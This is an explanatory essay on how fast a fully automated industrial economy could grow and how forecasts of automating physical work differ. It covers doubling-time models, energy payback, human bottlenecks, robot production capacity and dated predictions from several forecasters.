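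Binder's timetable also assumes that robots and AI can do every job from the first day. Companies would probably automate some jobs years before others, and investors would start expanding machinery and power production before every job was automated. That would shorten the wait after full automation. China might have a further advantage because it already makes far more steel and machinery than the United States and would need to rearrange less of its economy. But the first automated building crews would still be learning, so early factories could take longer to finish than the model assumes.

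## What would speed that growth up, and what would stall it

The pace at which a fully automated industry doubles would probably change over time. Companies would redesign production around machines, and Binder estimates that this could cut the doubling time to four to eight months without any new inventions. Growth could also stall if people still had to do some of the work or if governments didn't allow the factories. Economists who expect slow growth mostly assume that people will keep doing an essential part of the work for decades.

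### Learning by building

An experience curve describes how a product gets cheaper as its makers gain practice. Each time cumulative production (the number ever made) doubles, the unit cost falls by about the same percentage. If that percentage is 20%, a robot that costs $100,000 when its maker has built 1,000 would cost $80,000 after 2,000 and $64,000 after 4,000. After 8,000, the third doubling, it would cost about $51,000, roughly half the original cost.

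In an automated economy, growth also speeds up when robots take less material and machine time to build. If each robot takes half as much of both, the same factories can build twice as many a year. In a Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles.

Suppose the number of robots initially doubles once a year, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take 3 years, the next three take 1.5, and the three after that take 0.75. After 5.25 years, there are 512 times as many robots. The sum 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … approaches 6, so on paper the number of robots becomes infinite after six years. This would take two years if the growth rate doubled after every doubling, and ten years if it doubled after every five.

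Physical limits have to break this pattern before the six years are up. If it continued, a million robots would become a trillion, more than a hundred for every person, about three weeks before the end. In the final days, the stock would have to double every few hours, but ships need weeks to deliver ore. So the calculation is useful only for the first few rounds.

The evidence for the range of one to five is also weak. Humanoid makers have built too few robots to establish an experience curve, and market researchers disagree on how many they have built. Prices are hard to compare because some robots are child-sized and others are full-size. Forethought's table includes figures from research by Bloom and colleagues on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. These range from 0.2 for computer chips to between 2 and 10 for farming. But research effort is different from production experience,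 and robots contain both chips and parts that improve much more slowly, such as gears.

Past experience curves may also mislead because much of what companies learned was how to use less labour. Binder calculated the maximum growth rate the US economy could have reached with free labour at several dates since 1947, and it has more than halved. Over those decades, American industry came to produce far more per worker but used more machinery for each unit of output. Experience alone therefore doesn't guarantee that machines will multiply faster. But companies had little reason to economise on machinery while labour was expensive, and they would have a very strong reason to after full automation.

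### Production methods for an economy without workers

The baseline estimate of one to two years per doubling assumes that robots replace the workers but production methods stay as they were in 2017. Binder also calculated how fast the economy could grow if companies chose methods suited to cheap robot labour, using only technology that exists or has existed.

The change Binder trusts most is to stop paying for things that only people need. A mine without miners needs no canteen, payroll department or office block. He went through the official tables row by row and removed such items. He also took 10% off the cost of factory buildings, vehicles and mobile machinery, because they would no longer need toilets, changing rooms or driver's cabs.

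Better management adds less. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder assumes AI could close about a third of this gap, because the rest comes from factors like location, pricing and measurement errors. That assumption is far more cautious than Forethought's threefold gain from better-run organisations.

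Cheaper, shorter-lived machinery could help more. When a company can borrow at 5%, a press that lasts 30 years is a good buy. But an economy that doubles every year grows about a billionfold in 30 years, so for most of its life the press would be a negligible share of all machinery. A lighter press that wears out sooner would be better, because the saved steel could go into other machines now. This has limits, since a foundation still has to carry the same load and a power cable the same current.

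Companies would also use more labour and less machinery. In Binder's model, robots and computing do a worker's job for about 8% of the wage. A 1947 steel mill that needs fifty workers could then be a better choice than a modern one that needs five, because it needs less machinery per tonne of steel. Binder had the model choose the cheapest method for each of 97 products, comparing methods from at least some of the years 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017.

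The table shows results for an economy that reinvests everything, runs its plants at emergency utilization and builds at the fastest pace yet shown to be possible.

| Production methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods without offices and other human overhead | 0.88 | 9 months |
| The same, with better management, lighter machinery and more labour | 1.28 | 6.5 months |
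| Cheapest methods since 1947 for the most comparable products, without human overhead | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Cheapest methods since 1947 for all 97 products, with better management and lighter machinery | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

Binder's central range is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or four to eight months per doubling. He is less sure about management, lighter machinery and the switch to more labour than about removing human overhead. His upper estimates of how much lighter each kind of equipment could be came from the AI model Claude and are not based on measurements. The estimates of how readily companies swap machinery for labour come from small changes in wages and may not hold when labour becomes more than 90% cheaper. The comparison with older methods is most convincing for products like electricity and aluminium, which have changed little. For much of the machinery, Binder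 could compare only inflation-adjusted sales.

The older methods also make growth more dependent on cheap robots. If a robot's work cost 80% of a human wage instead of 8%, companies would have little reason to go back to the mills of 1947. Robots would first have to become fast and dependable enough to bring the cost down to 8%, so the gain from older methods would probably come late.

Delays also matter more when growth is faster. If new capital takes half a year to start working, doubling each machine's output raises a growth rate of 0.70 only to 1.13, because faster growth leaves a larger share of the economy's capital under construction at any given time.

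### Energy payback

Even an economy with free machines would need energy to make more of them. The energy payback time of a power source is how long it takes to produce the energy that went into building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to build and produces 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that used all its energy to build such panels could increase its energy supply by 10% a day at most, which means doubling it about every seven days. The general rule is:

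maximum growth rate = 1 / energy payback time

Binder estimates that utility-scale solar panels would take about 1.6 years to generate the energy used to make them, if they were made with today's methods in an economy that had replaced fossil fuels with electricity. That economy couldn't keep doubling faster than about every 13 months, or about every 17 months after allowing for everything else it needs. With today's energy mix, Binder's estimate of the doubling time falls to seven months, because oil and gas wells take about six weeks to produce the energy used to build them. But burning fossil fuels on that scale would emit enormous amounts of carbon dioxide long before the fuel ran out.

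Solar panels take so long to generate the energy used to make them partly because makers build them to survive 25 years outdoors. Binder sketches a system that would last only one year. The panel is a plastic film of about 100 grams per square metre, similar to the sheeting farmers lay over fields, and is held down with steel staples. The film contains two very thin layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light. Iron-air batteries supply power at night. They store energy by turning iron ore into metallic iron and release it by letting the iron rust.

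With a 1,000 km transmission line, this system would take about ten days to generate as much energy as it took to make its materials. Including the factories that make the system and the time needed to build them, Binder estimates that the energy supply could double every 16 days. Long transport delays between production steps would increase the doubling time to about a month at most in the designs he considered.

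Nobody has built such a system, and several parts are untested. Perovskite cells of this type have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, but no company makes them on a large scale. Binder assumes whole panels would reach about 25% and survive a year of weather inside plastic less than a tenth of a millimetre thick. A catalyst in the batteries has run for hundreds of hours in tests, but it would have to last a year. Binder used Claude to help design the system and estimate the lightest factory that could carry out each production step.

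Even if it worked, energy supply couldn't keep doubling every 16 days for long. Current reserves of caesium and iodine would run out once supply reached around 100 terawatts, five or six times what it is today. Panels on all the world's land would provide about 6,000 terawatts, which supply would reach after a little over eight doublings, or less than five months.

The 16-day limit applies only to energy production. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but robots and chips might not, because their supply chains are much longer. With today's methods, even free energy would raise the growth rate of his modelled economy to only about 1.5 a year, which means doubling every five and a half months. This is a good reason to treat doubling in weeks as a physical limit and four to eight months as the better-supported estimate if full automation happens.

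### Why a few human tasks could hold back the rest

All of these estimates assume that machines can do every industrial job. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti study what happens while people still have to do some of them. They call such tasks weak links because output depends on them, and doing more of other tasks can't fully make up for a shortfall in these.

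Suppose a company's output depends equally on design, machining and installation:

output = 3 / (1/design + 1/machining + 1/installation)

If the company can do 100 units of each, its output is 100. If AI makes design ten times as productive, output rises to 143. If AI makes design infinitely productive, output rises only to 150, because the company can't install its machines any faster. The formula corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the value that Jones and Tonetti mainly use. The elasticity measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another.

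They apply the same reasoning to the US economy. Software accounts for about 2% of output, so making it infinitely productive would raise total output by only about 2%. Doing the same for cognitive work that accounts for a third of output would raise the total by 50%. That is less than one doubling, but over ten years it would still add about 4 percentage points to annual growth.

The history of computers supports the idea of weak links. Chips now have tens of millions of times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but computing has become so cheap that the share of US business income paid to computers and other information technology has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if no tasks had moved from people to machines after 1950, US business would have had essentially no productivity growth since. In their account, growth comes from automating more of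 the weak links, while better machines for already automated tasks soon stop helping much.

They then simulate a future in which automation continues in line with this history, including in research. Growth speeds up for at least 75 years, but slowly. Output per person is 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and 19% higher by 2060. If AI also makes research 25% more productive in one step, the gain after 20 years is 22% instead of 4%.

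The paper is a very preliminary draft and warns that its numbers will change. Its estimates of how many tasks machines had taken over in each period came from ChatGPT, and it calls them the weakest part of its results. Its assumption that AI will automate work in much the same way as earlier machines did matters even more for the future of factories. If one AI model can learn to run many kinds of machine, automation could go much faster than it did between 1950 and 2023, but we can't use the simulation to predict whether that will happen.

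### What happens to the workers

In the example with three tasks, the designers who lost their work to AI did nothing afterwards. If they moved to machining and installation, the company could do 150 units of each, and its output would be 225 instead of 150. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of arguments on both sides, assumes that displaced workers move to other tasks in this way across the whole economy. With the same elasticity of 0.5, it finds that output could rise 100-fold if people still had to do 10% of tasks. If the displaced workers didn't move, the same formula would give only a tenfold rise.

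Binder uses a simpler version of the argument. If people must still do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to that one, and production can grow 20-fold before workers run short. That is a little more than four doublings, and he expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

Both calculations probably understate how hard it is to move workers into new jobs. A payroll clerk couldn't learn to repair a press by next month, and some clerks would never learn. If only half of the freed workers could learn the remaining job, production in Binder's example could grow about tenfold. AI direction could speed up the training, but it would help less with jobs that require strength or practised manual skill.

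The 100-fold figure also assumes an almost unlimited supply of AI labour. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI added only nine times the existing input to every task, output could rise tenfold at most. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. Chip makers have expanded since then, but robots would also have to become plentiful before AI could add that much labour to physical tasks.

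Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year. A 100-fold rise would be that fast only if it took less than about 18 years. Over a century, it would average less than 5% a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate whether AI workers would be cheap enough for growth to take off without new technology. Using a common estimate of the human brain's computing power, they get about $15,000 per worker, excluding the cost of robots. Growth could then pass 30% a year if the economy invested a fifth of its output. But Binder's computing costs rest on the same brain estimate, so both results could be wrong for the same reason. If the brain did ten times as much computing as estimated, explosive growth would look unlikely at Erdil and Besiroglu's hardware prices.

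They conclude that none of the nine objections they examined rules out explosive growth, but that nobody should be very confident it will happen. They complain that many critics name a bottleneck without calculating how much growth it would still allow. That is a fair criticism of general appeals to "physical limits", but not of Jones and Tonetti, who calculate that a small set of tasks that machines never learn would eventually slow growth to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

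### Permits, land and politics

Binder's estimate of four to eight months assumes that nobody has to wait for permits. Suppose an economy can produce new capital equal to twice its existing stock each year, and new capital starts working after three months. By the delay formula, the economy doubles about every six months. If permits kept finished machinery idle for another year, it would double only about every 11 months. Companies could avoid much of this delay by applying before they ordered materials, provided they knew what they would need and could count on approval. Being refused a permit would do more harm than a predictable wait.

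Refusals are likely because rapid industrial growth takes up a lot of land. Mines, power lines and solar fields would spread into places where people live or farm. Unless companies used land more efficiently, each doubling would need roughly as much new land as all the earlier ones together. Erdil and Besiroglu list land and energy among the inputs that may be hard to increase quickly, and consider them a real source of uncertainty.

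Governments could also restrict automation itself, for example by limiting the training of large AI models or requiring human supervision of certain jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules could delay growth but are unlikely to prevent it. They cite England, which tried to keep the technology of the Industrial Revolution to itself by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. But people smuggled out machines and blueprints from the 1780s onwards, and Parliament gave up the bans in the 1840s.

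They expect AI rules to work more like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, than like the heavy restrictions many governments have put on nuclear power. They argue that AI offers far more money and military strength than nuclear power, so governments would find it much harder to give up. This seems right for AI models, which people can copy and run in many places. But factories are more like nuclear power stations, because they are large, easy to find and dependent on local approval.

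Binder replies that a ban in one place would move the factories elsewhere. If one US state banned the robots, its neighbours would get the investment, and if the United States gave them up, China might not. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from building or importing the machines, and Binder says someone would allow them.

The effect would depend on which countries chose to automate. China, with its large machinery industry, could expand quickly on its own. A small country without makers of chips, gears and machine tools would depend on imports, and if the large producers refused to sell to it, it would have to build those industries first. But if it managed to start automated production, exponential growth would make up for the small start within years. A choice not to automate would therefore hold only as long as the main industrial powers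 kept to it and controlled their exports.

Political systems may also differ in how fast they let industry expand. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in industrial growth, even if they were behind in developing AI. A government that can take land and ignore local objections could build sooner. It could also build the wrong things on a huge scale, so the advantage isn't certain.

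### Where the two sides disagree

The forecasts of explosive and slow growth are less contradictory than they look. Jones and Tonetti find that growth also explodes in their model if machines eventually take over every task. To explain why this takes so long, they use a simplified equation:

growth rate = starting growth rate × (output / starting output)^0.4

By this equation, the growth rate doubles after every 2.5 doublings of output, well within Davidson and Hadshar's range of one to five for robots. Output becomes infinite after 1 / (0.4 × starting growth rate) years. Jones and Tonetti start with growth of 1.4% a year, which gives 178 years. An economy already doubling every year has a starting growth rate of 0.69, which gives 3.6 years. So the two sides assume a similar acceleration, and nearly all of the difference between their timelines comes from where they start. Binder and Forethought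 start after machines have taken over the work, while Jones and Tonetti start from today's economy, in which people still do much of it.

The two forecasts also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti forecast income per person, which includes services such as haircuts, teaching and care for the elderly. Binder counts physical output such as steel, machines and buildings. If factories ran without people but nurses and teachers remained essential, physical output could double every year while measured income grew much more slowly. Both forecasts could then be right, but the income forecast would be a poor guide to how many factories or weapons a country could build.

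The factual disagreement is over how quickly the remaining human tasks in industry will be automated, and whether people released from other work can do them in the meantime. Jones and Tonetti base their answer on seventy years of slow automation. Binder expects AI that can do all remote work to be able to operate robots too, so most of the remaining tasks would be automated at about the same time. Records of all the human hours behind each unit made in automated plants could help settle this. If those hours fell by a few per cent a year, that would support Jones and Tonetti's approach. If they halved every year across many kinds of plant, the history of earlier machines would be a poor guide.

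## Forecasts with dates, and what they count

Published dates for automating physical work run from 2028 to 2116. The range is wide partly because forecasters are dating different events, such as a robot assembling a wardrobe and an industry needing no workers. But two writers who accepted the same definition of an industry without people still gave dates about 40 years apart. They disagreed mainly about robot bodies and how fast the world could build them.

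### Furniture, a model car and a small house

The earliest dates are for tasks a robot can do on its own, whether or not a factory would pay for it. In October 2026, volunteer forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines their predictions, estimated that commercially available robots would be able to build IKEA furniture by November 2029 and a personal computer by February 2030. They estimated that general-purpose robots would be able to build a small house by August 2032.

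Only 32, 23 and 16 people had answered these questions, so a few new forecasters could move the dates a lot. Still, assembling flat-pack furniture is a sensible test. It involves screws, dowels and panels that jam if they go in crooked, so it is closer to factory assembly than moving totes is. A furniture maker would also want to know how many wardrobes the robot finishes per shift.

A much more popular Metaculus question is when the "first general AI system" will be announced. Its criteria are mostly cognitive, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell the AI from a person. But the system must also be able to assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people, and one successful demonstration is enough.

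In February 2025 the Metaculus forecast was mid-2030, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). By July 2026 it had moved to October 2032, even though language models had improved greatly. The model car test may be why the date is so far off, but Metaculus doesn't publish a separate date for each criterion. Since one system has to pass every test, a robot could build the car years before the question resolves.

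Forecasts seem to give later dates when they require the robot to be reliable. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024) cites a Metaculus median of 2035 for a "reliable and general household robot". That forecast is two years old, and homes vary more than factories, so a robot that stays at one workstation may be reliable before 2035.

### Why a date for AGI isn't a date for factories

Many of the best-known AI forecasts don't include physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for example, use a definition of AGI that requires AI to outperform at least 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of "non-physical tasks". An AI system could meet this definition by designing gearbox housings, writing controller code and planning maintenance, while people still loaded castings and changed bearings.

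The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, dates an even narrower event. Its "Automated Coder" is AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A few months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. (A median is the date that a forecaster thinks is as likely to be too early as too late.)

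The group's newest forecasts are in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out delays caused by governments. They could also come true even if no one had built a robot.

To get from such a date to automated factories, a forecaster must also estimate how long physical industry takes to follow. Forethought expects the industrial explosion to start after AI has begun to speed up its own development, and to go more slowly at first. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes two views of the pace. In the faster one, AI research takes off within 3 to 12 months and an accelerating industrial explosion follows. In the slower one, AI, technology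 and industry speed up together over 5 to 20 years. Someone who expected capable AI workers in 2030 and held the slower view would expect the industrial part to play out between about 2035 and 2050. The article assumes that such workers will exist and doesn't forecast when.

Scott Alexander thinks AI will surpass the best humans while industry is still adopting human-level AI. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he gives a 50% chance that AI goes from human-range to superhuman in less than four years, which is less time than he expects human-level AI to take to spread. If he's right, forecasts based on how quickly companies adopted earlier software could be too slow, because the AI would keep improving while companies adopted it, though better AI wouldn't shorten the time it takes to test gears.

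### Keeping up with a person

Few forecasts say when robots will work dependably at a single station, and most of those that do come from the industry itself. UBTech aims for its robots to reach 80% of a human worker's productivity by 2027, which requires raising output per robot by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7 in under two years. Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that the analyst Kelvin Lau considers the target ambitious but not unrealistic.

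The target is useful because its deadline is soon. But UBTech makes the robots, sets the target and chooses the tasks used to measure them. A robot could also reach 80% in a test and still need too many repairs. Jacobs points out that continuous factory use will require more durable joints.

The estimate in City News Service for wiring harnesses, welding, painting and polishing is at least eight more years, or 2034 at the earliest. That date matters most for wiring, which people still do largely by hand because cables bend and tangle. Fixed robot arms have welded and painted car bodies for decades, so 2034 isn't when those jobs will first be automated.

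Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) gives dates that point to the early or mid-2030s. Roland Berger is a consultancy that advises companies on entering markets like this one, so it has an interest in the market looking large and close. The report describes an industry consensus that the basic hardware design will settle around 2028 or 2029. Software, suppliers and regulation trail the hardware by an estimated three to five years, which would put them at about 2031 to 2034. The report gives five to ten years for work in open-ended surroundings.

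The same study gives good reasons to doubt an earlier date. Advanced robot hands last less than a year in high-volume use, and the cost of critical parts such as actuators has to fall by 50 to 90%. Roland Berger nevertheless projects an operating cost of about $2 an hour for a robot that costs $20,000 to $30,000. A $25,000 robot would have to work 12,500 hours, or two and a half years at 5,000 hours a year, before its purchase price alone averaged $2 an hour. The owner would have to replace today's hands at least twice in that time.

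City News Service and Roland Berger roughly agree on when humanoids might do more than load and carry. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Roland Berger relied partly on industry interviews and City News Service's estimate may come from similar conversations.

### How many robots by 2030

The most dramatic forecast of robot numbers is in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, superintelligent AI plans new factories in special economic zones in America and China in 2028 and instructs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and by the end of that year the zones produce a million new robots a month. On its own, this robot economy would double in about a year, and trade with the human economy shortens that time.

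Whether the million robots a month in *AI 2027* would be a large increase depends on the kind of robot. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the world made around 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, or 2.75 million a month, but most of them were vacuum cleaners. The robots in *AI 2027* presumably do factory and construction work, so the relevant estimates for 2025 are about 570,000 robot arms and 16,000 humanoids.

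The end of 2028 was also never everyone's best guess. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that nearly all of the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years for AI to take off, which is different from a median. An event with a 3% chance of happening each month is unlikely in any given month, but it will probably happen within two years. A scenario that always chose the most likely next step would therefore leave out too many surprises.

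The group now estimates that AI progress has been about 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. If the robot build-up slowed in proportion, counting from April 2025, production would reach a million robots a month between mid-2029 and the summer of 2030. These dates are only an illustration, because the group measured AI progress and not factory construction, and robots could easily fall further behind than software.

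Denain and Rivière ask a narrower question: if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, and everyone wanted to buy them, how many could the world be making three years later?

Denain and Rivière base their first answer on past emergencies. On their assumptions, humanoid production would be about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 and doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. In the most comparable cases, including American aircraft in the Second World War and drones in the war in Ukraine, a sudden rise in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. A similar rise would bring the growth factor for humanoids to between 3.5 and 5.5. After three years at those rates, production would reach roughly 9 to 34 million a year, close to the 10 to 30 million they report.

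Their second estimate, based on what a factory needs, is lower. A new plant takes six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West, so makers would spend much of 2028 on construction. Precision gearboxes are in shortest supply. The world makes about 3 million suitable planetary gearboxes a year, and a humanoid needs six, so even if robot makers bought them all, they could build only 500,000 humanoids a year. Allowing for expansion, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

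The second method seems more trustworthy, because the humanoid trend starts from so few robots and buyers wanted most of them for research or marketing. *AI 2027*'s 12 million robots a year is above the plausible range, and the scenario reaches it two years earlier. Part of the gap arises because Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human managers and mostly leave out robots that build robots. Superintelligent AI might design a humanoid with fewer precision gearboxes, but it would still have to wait for the first new factories.

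80,000 Hours gives a far larger number, 100 million to 1 billion human-sized robots a year, if the world's car factories switched to making them. At six planetary gearboxes each, 100 million humanoids would need 600 million gearboxes, 200 times what the world makes now. The number is therefore better read as an estimate of what car plants might assemble if the parts existed, and the article gives no year for it.

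### Market projections to 2050

Banks and consultancies usually forecast sales, which depend on price as well as on how well the robots work. Roland Berger projects a humanoid market of $300 billion in 2035 in its baseline and $750 billion in its optimistic case, rising to as much as $4 trillion in 2050. At $20,000 to $30,000 each, $300 billion would buy 10 to 15 million robots. Growing from 16,000 robots in 2025 to 10 million in 2035 would take a little over nine doublings, or one about every 13 months. That is slower than the recent trend for humanoids, but much faster than the growth in industrial robots over the past decade.

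Morgan Stanley, an investment bank that earns money when companies raise capital, projected in 2025 that more than a billion humanoids would be in use by 2050, about 90% of them in industry and commerce. It expected adoption to stay fairly slow until the mid-2030s. Roland Berger projected yearly sales rather than robots in use, but the two forecasts could imply similar numbers of robots. If robots cost $20,000 and lasted five years, sales of $4 trillion a year would mean 200 million new robots a year and a billion in use.

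The agreement between the two projections adds little confidence, because neither is based on factory results. Roland Berger bases its model on assumed costs, expected demand and comparisons with how other industries grew. Zaccone and colleagues' model of when androids might outnumber people also bases its path on Morgan Stanley's projection, so it can't be used to check that projection.

Public forecasts of robot sales can mislead readers who don't check what they count. Metaculus' *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots* (2024) showed a 33% chance that Tesla would do so by the end of 2027. Users noticed in the comments that "mass production" meant one thousand robots. Making a thousand identical humanoids would be a real achievement, but a car plant could absorb all of them with no visible effect on national statistics. Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively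 sold globally* (2024) showed an estimate of 3.47 million before 2031, but it counted only robots that do domestic tasks.

Price forecasts have become more optimistic. Forecasters gave a 45% chance in October 2025, and a 74% chance on Metaculus in July 2026, that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030. Several humanoids already cost less than that, so the uncertainty is about how much they can learn. A cheap robot that needs help every ten minutes could meet the forecast's criteria and still be too unreliable for a factory.

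### An industry that needs nobody

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, forecast when production could continue without people. She defined a "self-sufficient AI population" as AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, mines, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. She thinks this might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten, by early 2036.

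This is full closure for a whole industry, and it requires the machines to be in place. AI that could run a power station doesn't count if people still run the station. Cotra accepts this requirement because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once AI has the necessary abilities.

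In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debates the forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics. Lee uses the same definition, but his median is 50 years. He gives less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he has doubts about the robots' bodies. He doesn't think anyone is close to building the first humanoid with all the necessary abilities, and he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from that first one to 100 million or more that are cheap and easy to repair. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth buying, however good its controller is.

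Lee's main example is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches. He saw them working well on a university campus six years earlier and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that reliability, repair, the people who look after the robots, and thin profits all played a part.

Cotra replies that humanoids are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. If that is right, thousands of existing robots could become useful as soon as the AI improves, and the remaining question is how fast production can grow. She also thinks automating chip production would make much more money than automating lunch delivery, because AI companies already want more chips than the factories can make.

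They also disagree about how much work would be left for people. Lee expects specialised robots to do 95 to 99% of many jobs while a person does the rest. For example, someone has to be at a mine in Chile when its robot gets stuck, and someone has to crawl under a floor to connect a cable. Because these jobs are so spread out, he thinks even a highly automated economy would need far more than thousands of people. He would accept a date at least a decade earlier for an economy that ran on AI-directed human labour.

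Lee's argument about bodies fits the evidence on wear and slow reliability growth better than Cotra's. But 50 years seems long for machines that makers can redesign every year, and he says that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would show he was wrong. Cotra's date also covers a second route, in which superintelligent AI develops tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Anyone who finds that route unlikely has reason to expect ordinary factories to be automated later than her date.

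The AI Futures Project's newer scenario, *AI 2040*, shows a similar outcome with a slower start. Superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but America and China agree to delay it until 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy still roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, but it does show that they think something close to full automation could come years before superintelligence.

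### How much the wording matters

The largest gap due to wording comes from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that respondents gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

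An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt. The 69-year gap suggests that people picture chatbots and computers when they read "tasks", and nurses, plumbers and electricians when they read "occupations". Neither date is specific to factories, because the last job to be automated could be outside manufacturing, such as nursing or roofing.

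The table separates gaps that come from definitions from those that come from beliefs about robots or AI.

| Forecasts compared | Source of the gap | Dates | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in 2023: every task, or every occupation | Definition | 2047 and 2116 | 69 years |
| Lee: people directed by AI, or no people at all | Definition | By the 2060s and about 2076 | 10 years or more |
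| Metaculus: IKEA furniture, or a small house | Definition | November 2029 and August 2032 | Almost 3 years |
| Cotra and Lee: self-sufficient AI | Beliefs, mostly about robots | By 2036 and about 2076 | 40 years |
| Halstead: 60% and 80% chance of automated coding | Uncertainty about AI | January 2030 and January 2035 | 5 years |
| Kokotajlo: median for automated coding, before and after his update | Changed beliefs about AI | Late 2029 and mid-2028 | About 18 months |

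The last two rows come from one group that expects fast progress, so they understate how much people disagree about AI. Someone who doubts that AI will match human experts before 2050 would also put every other date later. But among people who expect very capable AI within ten years, different views on robot hands, repairs and supply chains explain more of the disagreement about factories than different views on the speed of AI progress.

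### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of full automation have long been too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2011 Terry Gou, the head of Foxconn, made a much more practical forecast that the company would have a million robots within three years. In 2016 it reported about 40,000, or 4% of that number, even though Gou owned the factories, had the money and knew the work.

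Forecasters can also judge their own predictions generously. Oxford Economics' *AI and robots in 2025* (2025) calls the firm's earlier prediction of rapid robot adoption in manufacturing "on target". The direction was right, but in 2019 the firm had said that the world's stock of industrial robots could reach as many as 20 million by 2030. The stock was about 5 million at the end of 2025. Even if installations grew as the International Federation of Robotics expects and no robots were retired, it would reach only about 9 million by the end of 2030.

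Elon Musk's forecasts for Optimus have been more accurate about demonstrations than about factory work. In August 2021 he said Tesla would probably have a prototype the following year, and it did. In April 2024 he expected the robot to do useful tasks in Tesla's factories by the end of that year, with sales to other companies possible by the end of 2025. Three months later he expected Tesla to build the robot in low volume for its own use in 2025 and in high volume for others in 2026. In January 2026 he said Tesla's factories weren't using Optimus in any material way. Outside forecasters had been more cautious. In October 2025, 161 people on Metaculus put the first sales to American consumers at May 2029, with a range from July 2027 to June 2033.

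Sceptics get dates wrong too. Rodney Brooks has published dated predictions since January 2018 and scores them every year. He was right that driverless cars would spread much more slowly than carmakers were promising. But he also predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose their pick-up and drop-off points freely, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024, although remote staff help the cars when their software has trouble.

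In the same list, Brooks predicted that dexterous robot hands wouldn't be generally available before 2030, and hoped they would be by 2040. He will have been too pessimistic again if, before 2030, factories can buy a hand that routes cables and lasts more than a year doing it.
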